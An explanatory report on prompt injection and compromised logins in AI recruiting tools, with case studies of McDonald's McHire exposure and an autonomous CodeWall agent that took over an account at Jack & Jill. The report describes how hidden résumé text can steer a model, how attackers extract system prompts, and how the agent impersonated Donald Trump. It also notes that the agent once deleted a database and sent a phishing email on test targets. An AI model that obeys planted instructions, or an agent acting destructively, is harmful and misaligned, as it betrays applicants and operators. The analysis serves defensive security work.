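# Prompt injection and compromised tools in business and recruitment AI: documented cases and their common failures

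## The parts of a business AI system and how each can be compromised

Companies use AI systems to screen job applicants, answer questions from staff, and send messages or change records in other software. Such a system is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model is connected to ordinary business software such as web pages, databases, login systems and email. In 2025 and 2026 outsiders got into several of these systems, or showed that they could, including recruiting tools, a sales chatbot and the AI platforms of three consultancies. Some attacks used *prompt injection*, text that makes a language model follow the wishes of whoever planted it instead of those of its operator or user. Others did not target the model but used a weak login, an exposed database or a stolen digital key. None of these cases involved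 an AI agent exceeding its instructions unprompted.

### One request through a hiring assistant

A retailer might rent a hiring assistant from a software company. The retailer is the *deployer*, the organization that uses the AI system, and the software company is the *vendor*. A recruiter asks the assistant to rank this week's applicants for the store manager's job and invite the best three to an interview. Applicants use the same assistant through a chat window, where they upload résumés and ask about shifts and pay.

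An attacker can start as a user of the system. Anyone who guesses or steals the recruiter's password can see whatever she can. An applicant has no such login but can still use the chat window for *direct prompt injection*, which means typing malicious instructions directly to the model. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a risk catalogue from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gives the example of an attacker who tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data and send emails.

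The recruiter's request goes first to the web application, the program behind the pages in her browser. This program has to check who she is and, separately, what she is allowed to see. When a system has a *missing authorization check*, it confirms that someone is logged in but not that they are allowed to see or do what they request. Suppose the vendor numbers its job applications. An applicant with a valid login opens her own file, changes the number in the request by one, and receives another applicant's file. McHire, McDonald's recruiting chatbot, had a fault of this kind.

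The web application relies on *endpoints*, addresses at which a program accepts requests from other programs. An attacker can bypass the vendor's web pages, and any restrictions built into them, by writing a small program that sends whatever requests he likes straight to an endpoint. If the vendor forgot to require a login at one endpoint out of two hundred, anyone who finds that endpoint can use it.

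Endpoints often pass their input to a database, which can allow *SQL injection*, an attack in which the database wrongly executes input as part of a command. SQL is the language programs use to give databases commands. If the hiring assistant lets recruiters search by surname, a careless programmer may write code that inserts the typed surname directly into the command. An attacker can then enter a "surname" that ends the intended command and starts another, which might copy out every applicant's record or delete the table. The technique is almost thirty years old, but it still played a part in the 2026 case of Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant.

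The application next assembles the text the model will read. The *system prompt* comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. The vendor might use it to list the hiring criteria and forbid any discussion of other candidates. Attackers like to read system prompts because the rules show them what they need to get around, and reading one can be easy. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2022) got an early OpenAI model to reveal its developer's prompt by typing a single sentence. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks in LLM applications, reproduced in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, ranks "hidden context exposure" eighth. An attacker who can edit the system prompt is more dangerous than one who can only read it, because the edit changes the answers every user gets and a deployer who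 checks for altered program code will not find it.

Next the application fetches passages from the *retrieval store*, a collection of indexed documents, and gives them to the model. Here the store holds the résumés, the job description and the retailer's pay policy. A thief may want to copy these documents, but the store is also open to *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as an email or a résumé. Applicants can do this because they write the résumés that go into the store. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's account, and the attack doesn't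 depend on her typing anything wrong.

Then the model runs. Most vendors send requests to it partly through software libraries that other people maintain. A *supply-chain attack* tampers with software in order to reach the organizations that install it. Cisco, which sells network and security products, points out that any component, including open-source models and third-party data, can bring a security problem into the whole system. A tampered library runs with the rights of the program that loads it. If that program can read the vendor's passwords and keys, the attacker's code can read them too, without having to trick the language model.

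To send the invitations, the assistant needs *connected tools*, which are outside software that an AI system reads from or acts through, such as the recruiter's email and calendar. It connects to them with an *access token*, a digital key that lets one program act in another on a user's or company's behalf without a password. Anyone who copies a token can generally use it from elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it. A strong password doesn't prevent this, because the token represents a login that has already taken place. A *compromised tool* is a connected tool, software library or access token that an attacker controls or has tampered with.

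Connected tools also determine how much damage a successful prompt injection can do. An attacker can make an assistant that only writes rankings produce a bad one, but if the assistant can also search personnel files and send email, the attacker can make it send those files to a stranger. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the tools. The cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice in joint guidance in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies warned that each external data source, third-party tool and memory system widens the attack surface, and that giving an AI system more access than its task needs makes any compromise worse.

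The last part is the output. The recruiter sees three names with a few lines of reasons for each, and if planted text has changed the ranking, the reasons may well still sound sensible. Output can also leak data. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a model to summarize a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model put an image link into its answer. The user's browser fetches the image automatically, and the address it requests can carry pieces of the private conversation to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

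### Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Engineers know how to repair most of these faults, for example by adding the missing check, closing the endpoint or canceling the token. For SQL injection, the repair is the *parameterized query*. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats the surname only as a value, so if someone enters SQL commands as a surname, it searches for that text and finds no match instead of running the commands.

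When Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, he hoped that language models could likewise take their instructions in one parameter and the data in another. In April 2023 he added a note to his article saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given the architecture of language models at the time.

This is because the hiring assistant joins the system prompt, the retrieved résumés and the recruiter's request into one sequence. Software splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The word "approve" becomes the same list of numbers whether the vendor wrote it in the system prompt or an applicant wrote it in white letters at the foot of a résumé. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, then another, a process David C describes as "only ever 'next token'".

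Developers do mark the difference by putting untrusted documents between special delimiters, labeling each passage with its role, or adding a warning that what follows is only data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary. Training can make a model give much more weight to passages that carry the operator's label, but this is only a strong tendency, whereas the database follows a rule. Filters that look for suspicious phrases do not solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

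Some researchers go further and argue that a guarantee is impossible in principle. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, ask how well anyone could tell from a model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

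P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of numbers lie. It is 0 when trusted and untrusted text look exactly alike, which makes the error 50 percent, a coin toss. It is 1 when they never overlap, and the error is then zero. With a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred times. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides whether to refuse a request or use a tool, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode one message.

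The strength of this proof depends on how much trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model. Single tokens obviously overlap, because the word "the" occurs in both system prompts and résumés. But a model bases its decisions on later internal states, which also reflect a word's position and surroundings, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap without deriving it. They defend the assumption with published attacks in which a meaningless string of characters makes a model comply with a request it had refused. They also prove less than the title suggests. They show that a model cannot guarantee that its decisions about tools and refusals will stay the same when untrusted text changes its encoding but keeps its meaning. A command in a résumé usually adds meaning, so it usually falls outside this result. The preprint therefore gives a reason to distrust any promise of perfect prevention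 inside the model, but it does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice, which has to be measured. The result also does not apply to systems that enforce the separation of trusted and untrusted text by construction, such as those where a program outside the model decides which tools the model may use.

David C gives much the same practical advice, but for a different reason. He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to use conventional software to limit what the model can do, and to abandon any use where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

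### Origin of the idea

The early cases involved models that are now long out of date. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence containing an instruction, would follow the instruction, even when the prompt warned about such tricks. Willison named the attack "prompt injection" and compared it to SQL injection. Days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to repeat nonsense and post threats to overthrow the president.

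All of these people typed to the model themselves. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues published the first paper on indirect prompt injection, *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an attacker needs no access to the system if he can write something it will later retrieve. They listed web pages, emails, code repositories and images as carriers, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. The possible consequences they listed already included data theft through an email assistant, and planted text that copies itself from one mailbox to the next.

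### Three kinds of event and what each can prove

Reports about compromised AI systems tend to lump together events that differ a good deal as evidence of harm.

Many cases begin with a *weakness reported by a researcher*, who looks for a fault, finds one, tells the company and later publishes. If the company confirms the fault, or the researcher documents it well, this proves that the fault existed and what the researcher reached through it, but not that anyone else exploited it. Large figures need particular care. A researcher who opens five records and sees that the numbering runs into the millions has proven access to only those five. Access to the rest is an inference, though often a reasonable one. The company usually replies that it has found no sign of misuse, but the reliability of that reply depends on the quality of its logs.

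A *confirmed criminal breach* shows that someone has exploited the fault. SecurityWeek reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency drew a comparable line for an exercise with industry, counting an event as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardize[d]" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The victim's confirmation establishes that the system was harmed, but the reported amount of stolen data may still come only from the thieves, who have an interest in a high number. A breach at an AI company also does not show that the AI was at fault, because the intruder may have used a stolen token that would have worked just as well against a company with no language models.

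*Manipulation by ordinary users* is done by people who are neither researchers nor criminals. They include the people who teased the remote-work bot, a hijacking listed in the AI Incident Database, which is a public collection of such reports. They also include applicants who hide text in their résumés. These cases show that people without special skill try the technique on systems in daily use. A count of résumés with hidden text measures only attempts, and finding out whether the text moved anyone up requires comparing rankings with and without it. Any harm falls on other applicants, who will hardly ever learn of it.

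Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of LLM risks, for the third year running, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies defend hard against it, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals found it easier to use stolen passwords and tokens. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the best-known examples as still research demonstrations. It also cites an April 2026 Google study that found instructions planted on public web pages, some as pranks and some to steal data. Malicious attempts rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure counts only attempts and does not show how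 many of the instructions any model obeyed.

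## McDonald's recruiting chatbot, 2025

In 2025, about 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees, the independent businesses that run most of its restaurants, used the website McHire to recruit staff. On the site, a chatbot named Olivia collects applicants' contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test. McDonald's and its franchisees are the deployers, and the vendor is Paradox.ai, which sells hiring chatbots to many large companies.

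On 30 June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry told McDonald's and Paradox, the chatbot's vendor, that they could read other people's records in McHire. Carroll explained how in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on his site ian.sh. Paradox gave its version on 9 July in *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The two accounts agree about the faults but differ on how many people's data was exposed and what it included.

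### A failed injection and an easy login

Carroll and Curry became curious about McHire after seeing complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They applied for a job at their local McDonald's, gave the bot an email address, a phone number and the shifts they could work, and took the personality test, which asked whether phrases like "enjoys overtime" described them. The application then stalled, apparently until a human could review it.

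They then tried direct prompt injection on Olivia, without success. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* credited Paradox with seemingly having done a good job of securing the platform against such attacks. Carroll, however, said the bot seemed to be limited to a list of preset replies. This is plausible, because Lindsey Stanifer explains in a Paradox help page, *Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, that the standard assistant matches an applicant's question to a topic and sends back the client's approved answer, and that a large language model is an optional extra. An assistant of that kind can't follow an injected command, so the worst an attacker is likely to get from it is the wrong prepared answer. The help page dates from August 2026 and does not establish which version McHire ran a year earlier, so this is only the likely reason the attack failed. Prompt injection also failed at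 Jack & Jill, an AI recruiter that a researcher took over through its login system in 2026.

The researchers turned to the page where restaurant owners sign in. It directed McDonald's users to single sign-on, which verifies staff through their company's central login service, but it also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". Carroll and Curry followed the link and logged in with "123456" as both username and password. *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data of millions*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), notes that the account also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

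They were now administrators of a fictional test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox. This let them see how the software worked, but they had seen no real applicant's data and, as Carroll notes, had not yet shown any harm.

### Why one test account opened the whole system

The researchers applied for a job at the test restaurant and viewed their application from the employer's side. To display it, the browser sent a request to an endpoint with the chat's record number, about 64,185,742. They lowered the number and received the contact details of a real McDonald's applicant.

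This is the missing authorization check described earlier. The endpoint accepted any valid login, when it should have refused accounts that were not allowed to manage the restaurant the record belonged to. Security engineers call this flaw an *insecure direct object reference*, or IDOR, because the user refers directly to a stored object by its number and the system does not check their right to access it.

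The missing access check was a much more serious fault than the weak password. If the check had been in place, the weak password would have exposed only one fictional restaurant. A strong password on the test account would have kept Carroll and Curry out, but the endpoint would still have given records to other people. Carroll writes that anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox could have done the same. That group presumably included ordinary restaurant managers, but it did not include the general public. Kurt Knutsson, who writes about consumer technology for Fox News, called the endpoint "unauthenticated", but the researchers had to log in to use it.

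The fault was easier to exploit because McHire numbered its records in sequence, as Computing's *McDonald's AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants' details* pointed out. An attacker could write a short program to count down from the newest record. Long random numbers would have forced the attacker to guess, but McHire would still have needed the check. Paradox did not say in its statement whether McHire limited how many records one account could request.

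Olivia's only role in the exposure was to collect the data. No language model was involved, and an ordinary web form using the same endpoint would have exposed its applicants in the same way.

### Records reachable and records viewed

Carroll writes that the two faults gave access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. That figure matches the record number of the researchers' test application. According to Paradox, the researchers downloaded seven chat records to confirm the fault, and five of these contained the names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of candidates in the United States. Any access beyond these seven records is inferred from the numbering.

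The inference is fairly safe as far as access goes, since Paradox concedes that the researchers "may have briefly had access to the system containing all chat interactions". The number of people is much less certain. Paradox says that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information, and one person may also have applied to several restaurants. The number of applicants could therefore be far below 64 million, but Paradox gave no figure. Five of the seven records did contain personal data, but this does not refute the company, because seven records that the researchers picked themselves cannot support an estimate.

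The two sides also describe the contents differently. Carroll lists applicants' addresses, every change in an application's status, and the answers people had entered, such as their shifts. He adds that the endpoint returned an access token that an outsider could use to log in to the applicants' side of McHire as that applicant and read the raw chat. In its statement, Paradox did not mention the token but stressed that Social Security numbers had remained protected and that the records were chats and "NOT job applications". The second point is not very reassuring, since people applied for these jobs by chatting with Olivia.

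### The repair and the companies' statements

Carroll could not find a public contact for security reports at Paradox, so he and Curry emailed people there more or less at random. They sent their report to both companies at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's asked for technical details 38 minutes later, and by 7:31 p.m. the test login no longer worked. Paradox confirmed at 10:18 p.m. the next day that it had resolved both faults.

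Paradox says it fixed the problem "within a few hours", McDonald's says the same day, and Computing gives two days. All three could be right if Paradox repaired the endpoint on the first evening and told the researchers a day later. Carroll's timeline records only when he received confirmation of the repair.

McDonald's blamed its vendor, Paradox, in a statement that Knutsson quotes. It said it was disappointed by "this unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider" and had ordered Paradox to fix it immediately. Bernard (2025), in *Fast Food, Weak Passwords*, reports that critics say a company that hands millions of applicants' data to a vendor should verify the vendor's security. Paradox accepted responsibility and promised a public contact address for security reports and a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding faults.

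Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that Paradox set up the test account in 2019, while Knutsson says it existed before then. Paradox says that nobody had logged in to it since 2019 and that it "should have been decommissioned". The company later tightened its password rules but didn't change this account's password. It also paid for penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but none of them found the problem.

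Paradox says that only the two researchers viewed any candidate's information because, according to its records, no other outsider had used the test account. But the faulty endpoint also accepted other McHire accounts, so someone could have exploited the fault through one of those. To rule that out, Paradox would have had to search the endpoint's logs for accounts that requested records from restaurants they did not manage. Paradox did not say in its statement whether it did this.

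### Malware on employees' computers in Vietnam

Paradox also told its clients that the incident had affected only one of them. But a week later Krebs on Security (2025), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that malware had infected the computer of a Paradox developer in Vietnam who had administrator rights. Krebs had reviewed data from services that track stolen passwords, and found that the infection occurred at the end of June 2025, around the time Carroll and Curry made their report. The malware, sold on criminal forums as Nexus Stealer, copies saved passwords and whatever the victim types into web forms. It had taken hundreds of passwords, most of them weak and many only slightly different from one another.

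The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large clients, including Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. A modern password-cracking program can try all ten million seven-digit combinations almost instantly. Krebs also found that similar malware had infected the computer of a second Paradox employee in Vietnam at the end of 2024 and stolen data that included a login for GitHub, where programmers store code.

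Paradox confirmed the June infection and told Krebs that it was on the developer's personal device, that few of the passwords still worked, and that most were on the device only because he had moved the contents of a password manager from an old computer. It also said that since 2020 it had required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication, which would make a stolen client password much less useful.

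However, the stolen data included the developer's login for the single sign-on service itself. The password ended in digits that may stand for June 2025, which suggests that it was current. The malware also took a cookie, a small file that a browser keeps as proof of a completed login. The cookie was set to expire in December 2025. A thief who copies such a cookie can sometimes log in without the password or the second factor. It is unknown whether this one would have worked, because a login service can reject a cookie before it expires, and Paradox says it learned of the infection soon after it happened. According to Krebs, someone also appears to have offered to sell remote access to the infected computer.

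Krebs found that an administrator had reused a weak password across at least four clients besides McDonald's, and that malware had stolen employees' logins twice in about six months. These findings undermine the idea that the lapse was isolated. They do not contradict Paradox's claim that the McHire exposure affected a single client, since Krebs did not report that anyone had used the stolen passwords to enter another client's system.

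Security audits had not caught these habits. In February 2019 Paradox announced that it had passed audits against ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, two standards that corporate customers commonly ask for. When Krebs asked how that fitted with his findings, Paradox replied that at the time it had not held contractors to the same security standards as its own staff, and that this had since changed.

### What the data would be worth to a fake recruiter

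The McHire records would have helped scammers get people to hand over their Social Security and bank account numbers. The records did not contain these numbers, which identity thieves want most. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes fake recruiters who hold online interviews and set up phony onboarding portals that ask "new hires" for this information, supposedly to pay wages by direct deposit. The FTC says they often send an official-looking offer before any interview and press for the details before answering questions about the job.

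Most fake recruiting messages go to strangers, who can spot them more easily because they never applied for the job. The FTC tells people to be wary of such unexpected contact, but that advice would not have protected McHire applicants, who had applied and were waiting for an answer. A scammer with an applicant's record could have mentioned McDonald's, the shifts the applicant had offered to work and the stage the application had reached. With the access token, the scammer could also have read the applicant's conversation with Olivia and continued from where it stopped. The FTC also suggests checking whether an email comes from a corporate address, but an applicant to a local franchise may not know what address to expect.

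This kind of fraud is already profitable without inside information. Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*, reports that complaints about online job scams rose 19 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and puts losses at almost $300 million. The broadcaster KJRH cites FTC figures of 25,002 reports, $150.4 million in losses and a median loss of $2,000 for the last quarter of the year, though these also cover fake business opportunities. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted $362.9 million in employment fraud losses in 2025. None of these sources links any of the losses to McHire.

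### Misuse, lawsuits and regulators

Nobody appears to have documented any misuse of McHire data, and as of October 2026 the press does not seem to have reported any lawsuit or regulatory action over the exposure. Bernard suggested in July 2025 that large fines and lawsuits might not follow. The lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that none occurred, because someone who gets a convincing message from a fake recruiter has almost no way to find out where the sender got her details.

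Workday, a large supplier of personnel and finance software, still agreed to buy Paradox in August 2025, less than two months after Carroll and Curry reported the exposure. Workday (2025) announced on 1 October that it had completed the purchase and was offering the chatbot to its own customers, more than 11,000 organizations.

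## Jack & Jill: an AI recruiter taken over through its login system, 2026

In March 2026 CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, reported that its AI agent had combined four faults at Jack & Jill, a London company that recruits staff with AI voice agents, to become an administrator of a company account. Carroll and Curry had needed two faults to reach other people's records in McHire. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, described the attack in *AI vs AI* on 10 March, and nearly all the details come from him.

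### Two voice agents and two logins

Matthew Wilson and Saaras Mehan founded Jack & Jill in early 2025. Job seekers talk to "Jack", which asks about their experience and ambitions, reviews their CVs and suggests jobs. Employers talk to "Jill", which searches Jack's conversations and introduces a few candidates for each opening. According to the company's October 2025 announcement, published by Onrec as *Jack & Jill secures $20M Seed investment*, it had 12 employees, 49,000 candidates had spoken to Jack, and hundreds of companies used Jill. CodeWall lists Anthropic, Stripe and the British bank Monzo among its clients.

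Jack & Jill separated candidates from employers at login. Candidates signed up with an email address, while employers used single sign-on through Google or Microsoft. Each group had its own dashboard, and a candidate's account gave only limited access.

### From a page fetcher to administrator rights

The agent started with a tool for improving CVs. Candidates could paste in the web address of a job advertisement, and the vendor's server would fetch the page and analyze it. The server should have fetched only public pages, but it also accepted the addresses of Jack & Jill's internal services. This is called *server-side request forgery*, because the attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker could not make directly. Without logging in, the agent used the tool to copy the settings of the login service and the documentation of the platform's 220 endpoints. These showed it how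 the system was laid out, but the endpoints worth attacking still required a login.

One of the copied settings showed that test mode was on. Jack & Jill used Clerk, which supplies sign-up and login software to developers. Such software normally emails new users a one-time code, which they enter to prove that they control the mailbox. So that programmers can test a sign-up page without opening an email each time, Clerk lets them use addresses of a special form. According to Clerk's *Test emails and phones*, the service sends no email to these addresses and accepts a fixed code, which Clerk publishes in its documentation. With test mode on, an outsider could therefore log in with an address at any company's domain without having a mailbox there.

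Clerk turns test mode on by default only in the copies of its service that developers use for building and testing. On a live product, someone has to switch it on, which Clerk calls "highly discouraged". Either someone at Jack & Jill did so, or the company ran its live platform on a development copy. Even with test mode on, the fault looked moderate, because the outsider got only a candidate's account. Price thinks a human tester might have rated it medium and moved on.

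The agent next called an endpoint that assigned each user to a company by the domain of her email address (the part after the @ sign), creating a new company if none had that domain. This let an employer's recruiters join without an invitation, and it seemed safe as long as Google or Microsoft had confirmed the address. The login service put the address in a digitally signed token, so a user could not edit it without invalidating the signature. In test mode, however, the service signed addresses that nobody had verified.

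CodeWall calls this fault a lack of domain ownership verification, which is slightly misleading. Clerk distinguishes proving control of one mailbox at a domain, by receiving a code there, from proving control of the domain itself, by changing its entry in DNS, the internet's address directory. A client that had proven ownership of its domain would still have been open to this attack, because the false claim came from someone pretending to work there. Requiring that person to enter a code sent to the claimed address would have stopped it. Clerk also offers a setting that requires an administrator to approve any user with a matching address who asks to join.

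The agent's account now belonged to a company, so it could get administrator rights from the endpoint that sets up company administrators. The endpoint checked that the user was logged in, but not that they had used the employers' login. This is a missing authorization check, as in McHire. This flaw also looked harmless on its own, because only someone who already belonged to a company could gain anything from it, and such a person would normally have used the employers' login.

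Jack & Jill could have stopped the attack by turning off test mode, verifying the mailbox before assigning a company, or checking the login route before granting administrator rights. Repairing only the page fetcher would have been less reliable, because Clerk's test addresses are public and an attacker could have tried one without seeing the settings. The attacker would still have needed another way to find the two endpoints.

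Testers who judge faults one at a time can easily miss such a combination. Price describes a human tester who finds the endpoint that assigns users to companies, sees no way to control the email domain, and drops it. His agent had already found the test login and connected the two. Dragos Dimitriu, the compliance officer of hackajob, another AI recruiter, describes a related difficulty in a customer story from Hacktron. At least two engineers review every change to hackajob's code, but they don't see everything the changed lines interact with. In 2026 Hacktron's automated review found that a proposed chat feature checked ownership for one type of request but not for two others, so an ordinary user could have read another customer's communications. The engineers fixed it before release. Hacktron and CodeWall both sell automated tools, so they have an interest in stressing what human reviewers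 overlook.

### What CodeWall demonstrated

The agent carried out the whole attack on CodeWall's own company account at Jack & Jill. It signed up with an address at CodeWall's domain, and the platform's reply showed that the agent had joined an existing company with three users. After it completed the company setup, it was an administrator.

In that role it could read the signed recruitment contract and the team members' names, email addresses, roles and joining dates. It could create, edit and delete job posts, so an intruder could have advertised a false salary under the company's name. It could also use the company's AI assistant, which had access to job and candidate information.

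Price writes that the same steps would have worked against any client. He inferred this from how the endpoints worked, which is reasonable because the platform chose the company by email domain alone. The steps could still have failed against a client whose account Jack & Jill had set up differently. The test is also weak evidence of how much an intruder would have found in a large employer's account.

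Two weeks later, in Sowash's podcast interview *Hacking Jack & Jill*, Price went further and said the chain "allowed us to get access to other organizations recruitment data", including applicants' conversations with the AI. He may have been speaking loosely, since he later said only that one "could" log in as any client. In his write-up he doesn't describe entering another company's account. He lists an insecure direct object reference, the fault that opened McHire's records, among the early findings, but doesn't say what it exposed. The published evidence therefore covers only CodeWall's own account.

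The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports that even this part has no independent confirmation. CodeWall had published a similar test of McKinsey's platform the day before, and the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), found the fault credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. The Jack & Jill attack chain is at least plausible. Clerk describes test mode much as Price does. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) also reports that the security agencies of five English-speaking countries have warned that AI models can break into systems autonomously.

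### The severity score of 9.8

CodeWall rated the combined attack 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale on which scores of 9.0 and above are critical. The base score reflects how easy the attack is, for example whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker first needs an account or a victim's help. It also reflects how badly the attack could damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

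In version 3.1 of the scale, an attack with the worst rating on all these points gets about 3.9 for ease and 5.9 for damage, for a total of 9.8 if the damage stays within the system attacked. CodeWall did not publish its ratings, but this is the usual way to reach that score. The availability rating is debatable, because an administrator could delete a client's job posts but, as far as CodeWall showed, could not shut the platform down. A low availability rating would reduce the score to 9.4, which is still critical. CVSS does not measure how many people a fault affects or how likely anyone is to exploit it.

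### Twenty-eight exchanges with Jack

The agent also tried to manipulate Jack. The platform gave voice session credentials to anyone who asked, so the agent needed neither a login nor a company account. It joined a session and, posing as a candidate, questioned Jack using text-to-speech code it had written. The Decoder places this after the takeover, but CodeWall's timeline records the voice test on 1 March and the confirmed takeover on 5 March. CodeWall did not show that an outsider could join or overhear another candidate's conversation, which would have been much more serious.

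The agent had 28 exchanges with Jack. At first it asked about job opportunities, as a candidate might, and then about Jack's tools and how Jack searched for matches. Later it tried to build rapport before asking for things outside Jack's role. In the last exchanges it attempted direct prompt injection to obtain the system prompt or make Jack break its rules. Jack refused, and when asked to complete a sentence about its instructions, Jack compared them to KFC's secret recipe.

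In another exchange, the agent claimed to be Donald Trump, said he had bought Jack & Jill for $500 million, and demanded all candidate and company data. Jack addressed the caller as "Mr. President" but said he would have to speak to the humans behind the company. CodeWall says Jack acknowledged the purchase as real, but the reply hardly supports this, since Jack only called the news "an interesting turn of events" and handed over no data. Price says the voice did not sound like Trump's, so the exchange tested Jack's response to a false claim of authority rather than to a cloned voice.

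Jack did worse when the agent posed as a TechCrunch journalist, congratulated it on the $20 million and asked for exclusive details. Jack called the journalist "Seb", though the agent had given no name, and claimed to have read everything he had ever written. CodeWall regards this as a hallucination and guesses that "Seb" referred to Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the founder of Klarna. Jack also repeated the funding figure, but this was not a leak, because the agent had already mentioned it. The news had also been public since 16 October 2025, when SiliconANGLE published *Jack & Jill raises $20M to fix job hunting with conversational AI* (2025).

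"Seb" may have another explanation. In March 2026 Jack described the funding as "the big news today" and the company as six months into its mission. Both statements were true in October 2025 and match that month's announcement. The company may have written a playful answer to a journalist for the launch and left it in the system prompt. Jack would then have repeated the greeting instead of inventing it, revealing a harmless part of its instructions. Either way, Jack told a stranger that it knew him. A similar false statement about a salary or an employer could mislead a real candidate.

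Price says that the agent decided to speak to Jack entirely on its own. But according to a CIO.com article reposted on longform.social as *Jack & Jill went up the hill* (2026), he also says that its only instruction was to hack the target. Talking to Jack fell within that instruction, and the same article says that CodeWall chose Jack & Jill partly to test one AI against another. Price may still have been surprised by the method, since he had not known that the agent could produce speech.

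### Why resistance to injection did not protect the platform

Jack's refusals did not affect the takeover, because the agent did not need Jack to do anything. The login service accepted the test address, one endpoint assigned the company, and another granted administrator rights. Ordinary program code handled all three steps, and safeguards on a language model affect only what the model does with the text or speech it receives.

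The takeover would also have made prompt injection unnecessary, because an intruder with administrator rights could have simply asked the employer's assistant about candidates. The assistant probably would not have refused, since the platform would have identified the intruder as the client's administrator. CodeWall says its test account had access to this assistant but published no conversation with it.

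The 28 exchanges also do not establish that Jack resists injection reliably. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of 28 failures in a row would still be about 5 percent (0.9²⁸), so the result is compatible with a success rate of nearly one in ten. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because many of the exchanges were ordinary questions, not attacks. Apostol Vassilev, who works on AI security at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told Fortune (2026) that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

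It is also unclear what Jack could have revealed. If the vendor had given it no access to clients' contracts or other candidates' files, even a successful injection could not have extracted them. David C recommends this kind of limit, which would be a sounder protection than the refusals.

### The report and the repair

The agent began its test on 28 February 2026, and by 1 March CodeWall had documented several faults. On 5 March it confirmed the takeover and wrote to Jack & Jill's chief executive. CodeWall says the company issued a patch within an hour and that it verified the repair. In the podcast, Price recalled a reply within the hour and a fix "within the next hour or two". Both versions are plausible, because changing a single setting would have switched off test mode and broken the chain. CodeWall did not say which of the four faults the patch repaired. It published its account five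 days later.

Price says the agent found and combined the faults in less than an hour, although five days passed between the start of the test and the confirmed takeover. He is probably counting only the agent's running time, since he told Sowash that CodeWall gives it a two-hour window. The page fetcher and the open voice channel were among the faults documented on 1 March, but Jack & Jill seems to have learned of them only four days later.

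Price had not arranged the test with Jack & Jill. When the podcast's other host, Joel Cheesman, asked about this, Price said that many companies have policies inviting ethical hackers to look for faults, but he did not say that Jack & Jill had one. Testing a live platform with an autonomous agent carries some risk to the people whose data the platform holds. Price told CIO.com that during development on CodeWall's internal test targets, the agent had once deleted an entire database and another time sent a phishing email. He said CodeWall had since added guardrails and isolated test environments to prevent this.

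CodeWall also had a commercial reason to make the results sound dramatic. Price described the test as part of the company's marketing, and his written account ends by inviting companies to try the product.

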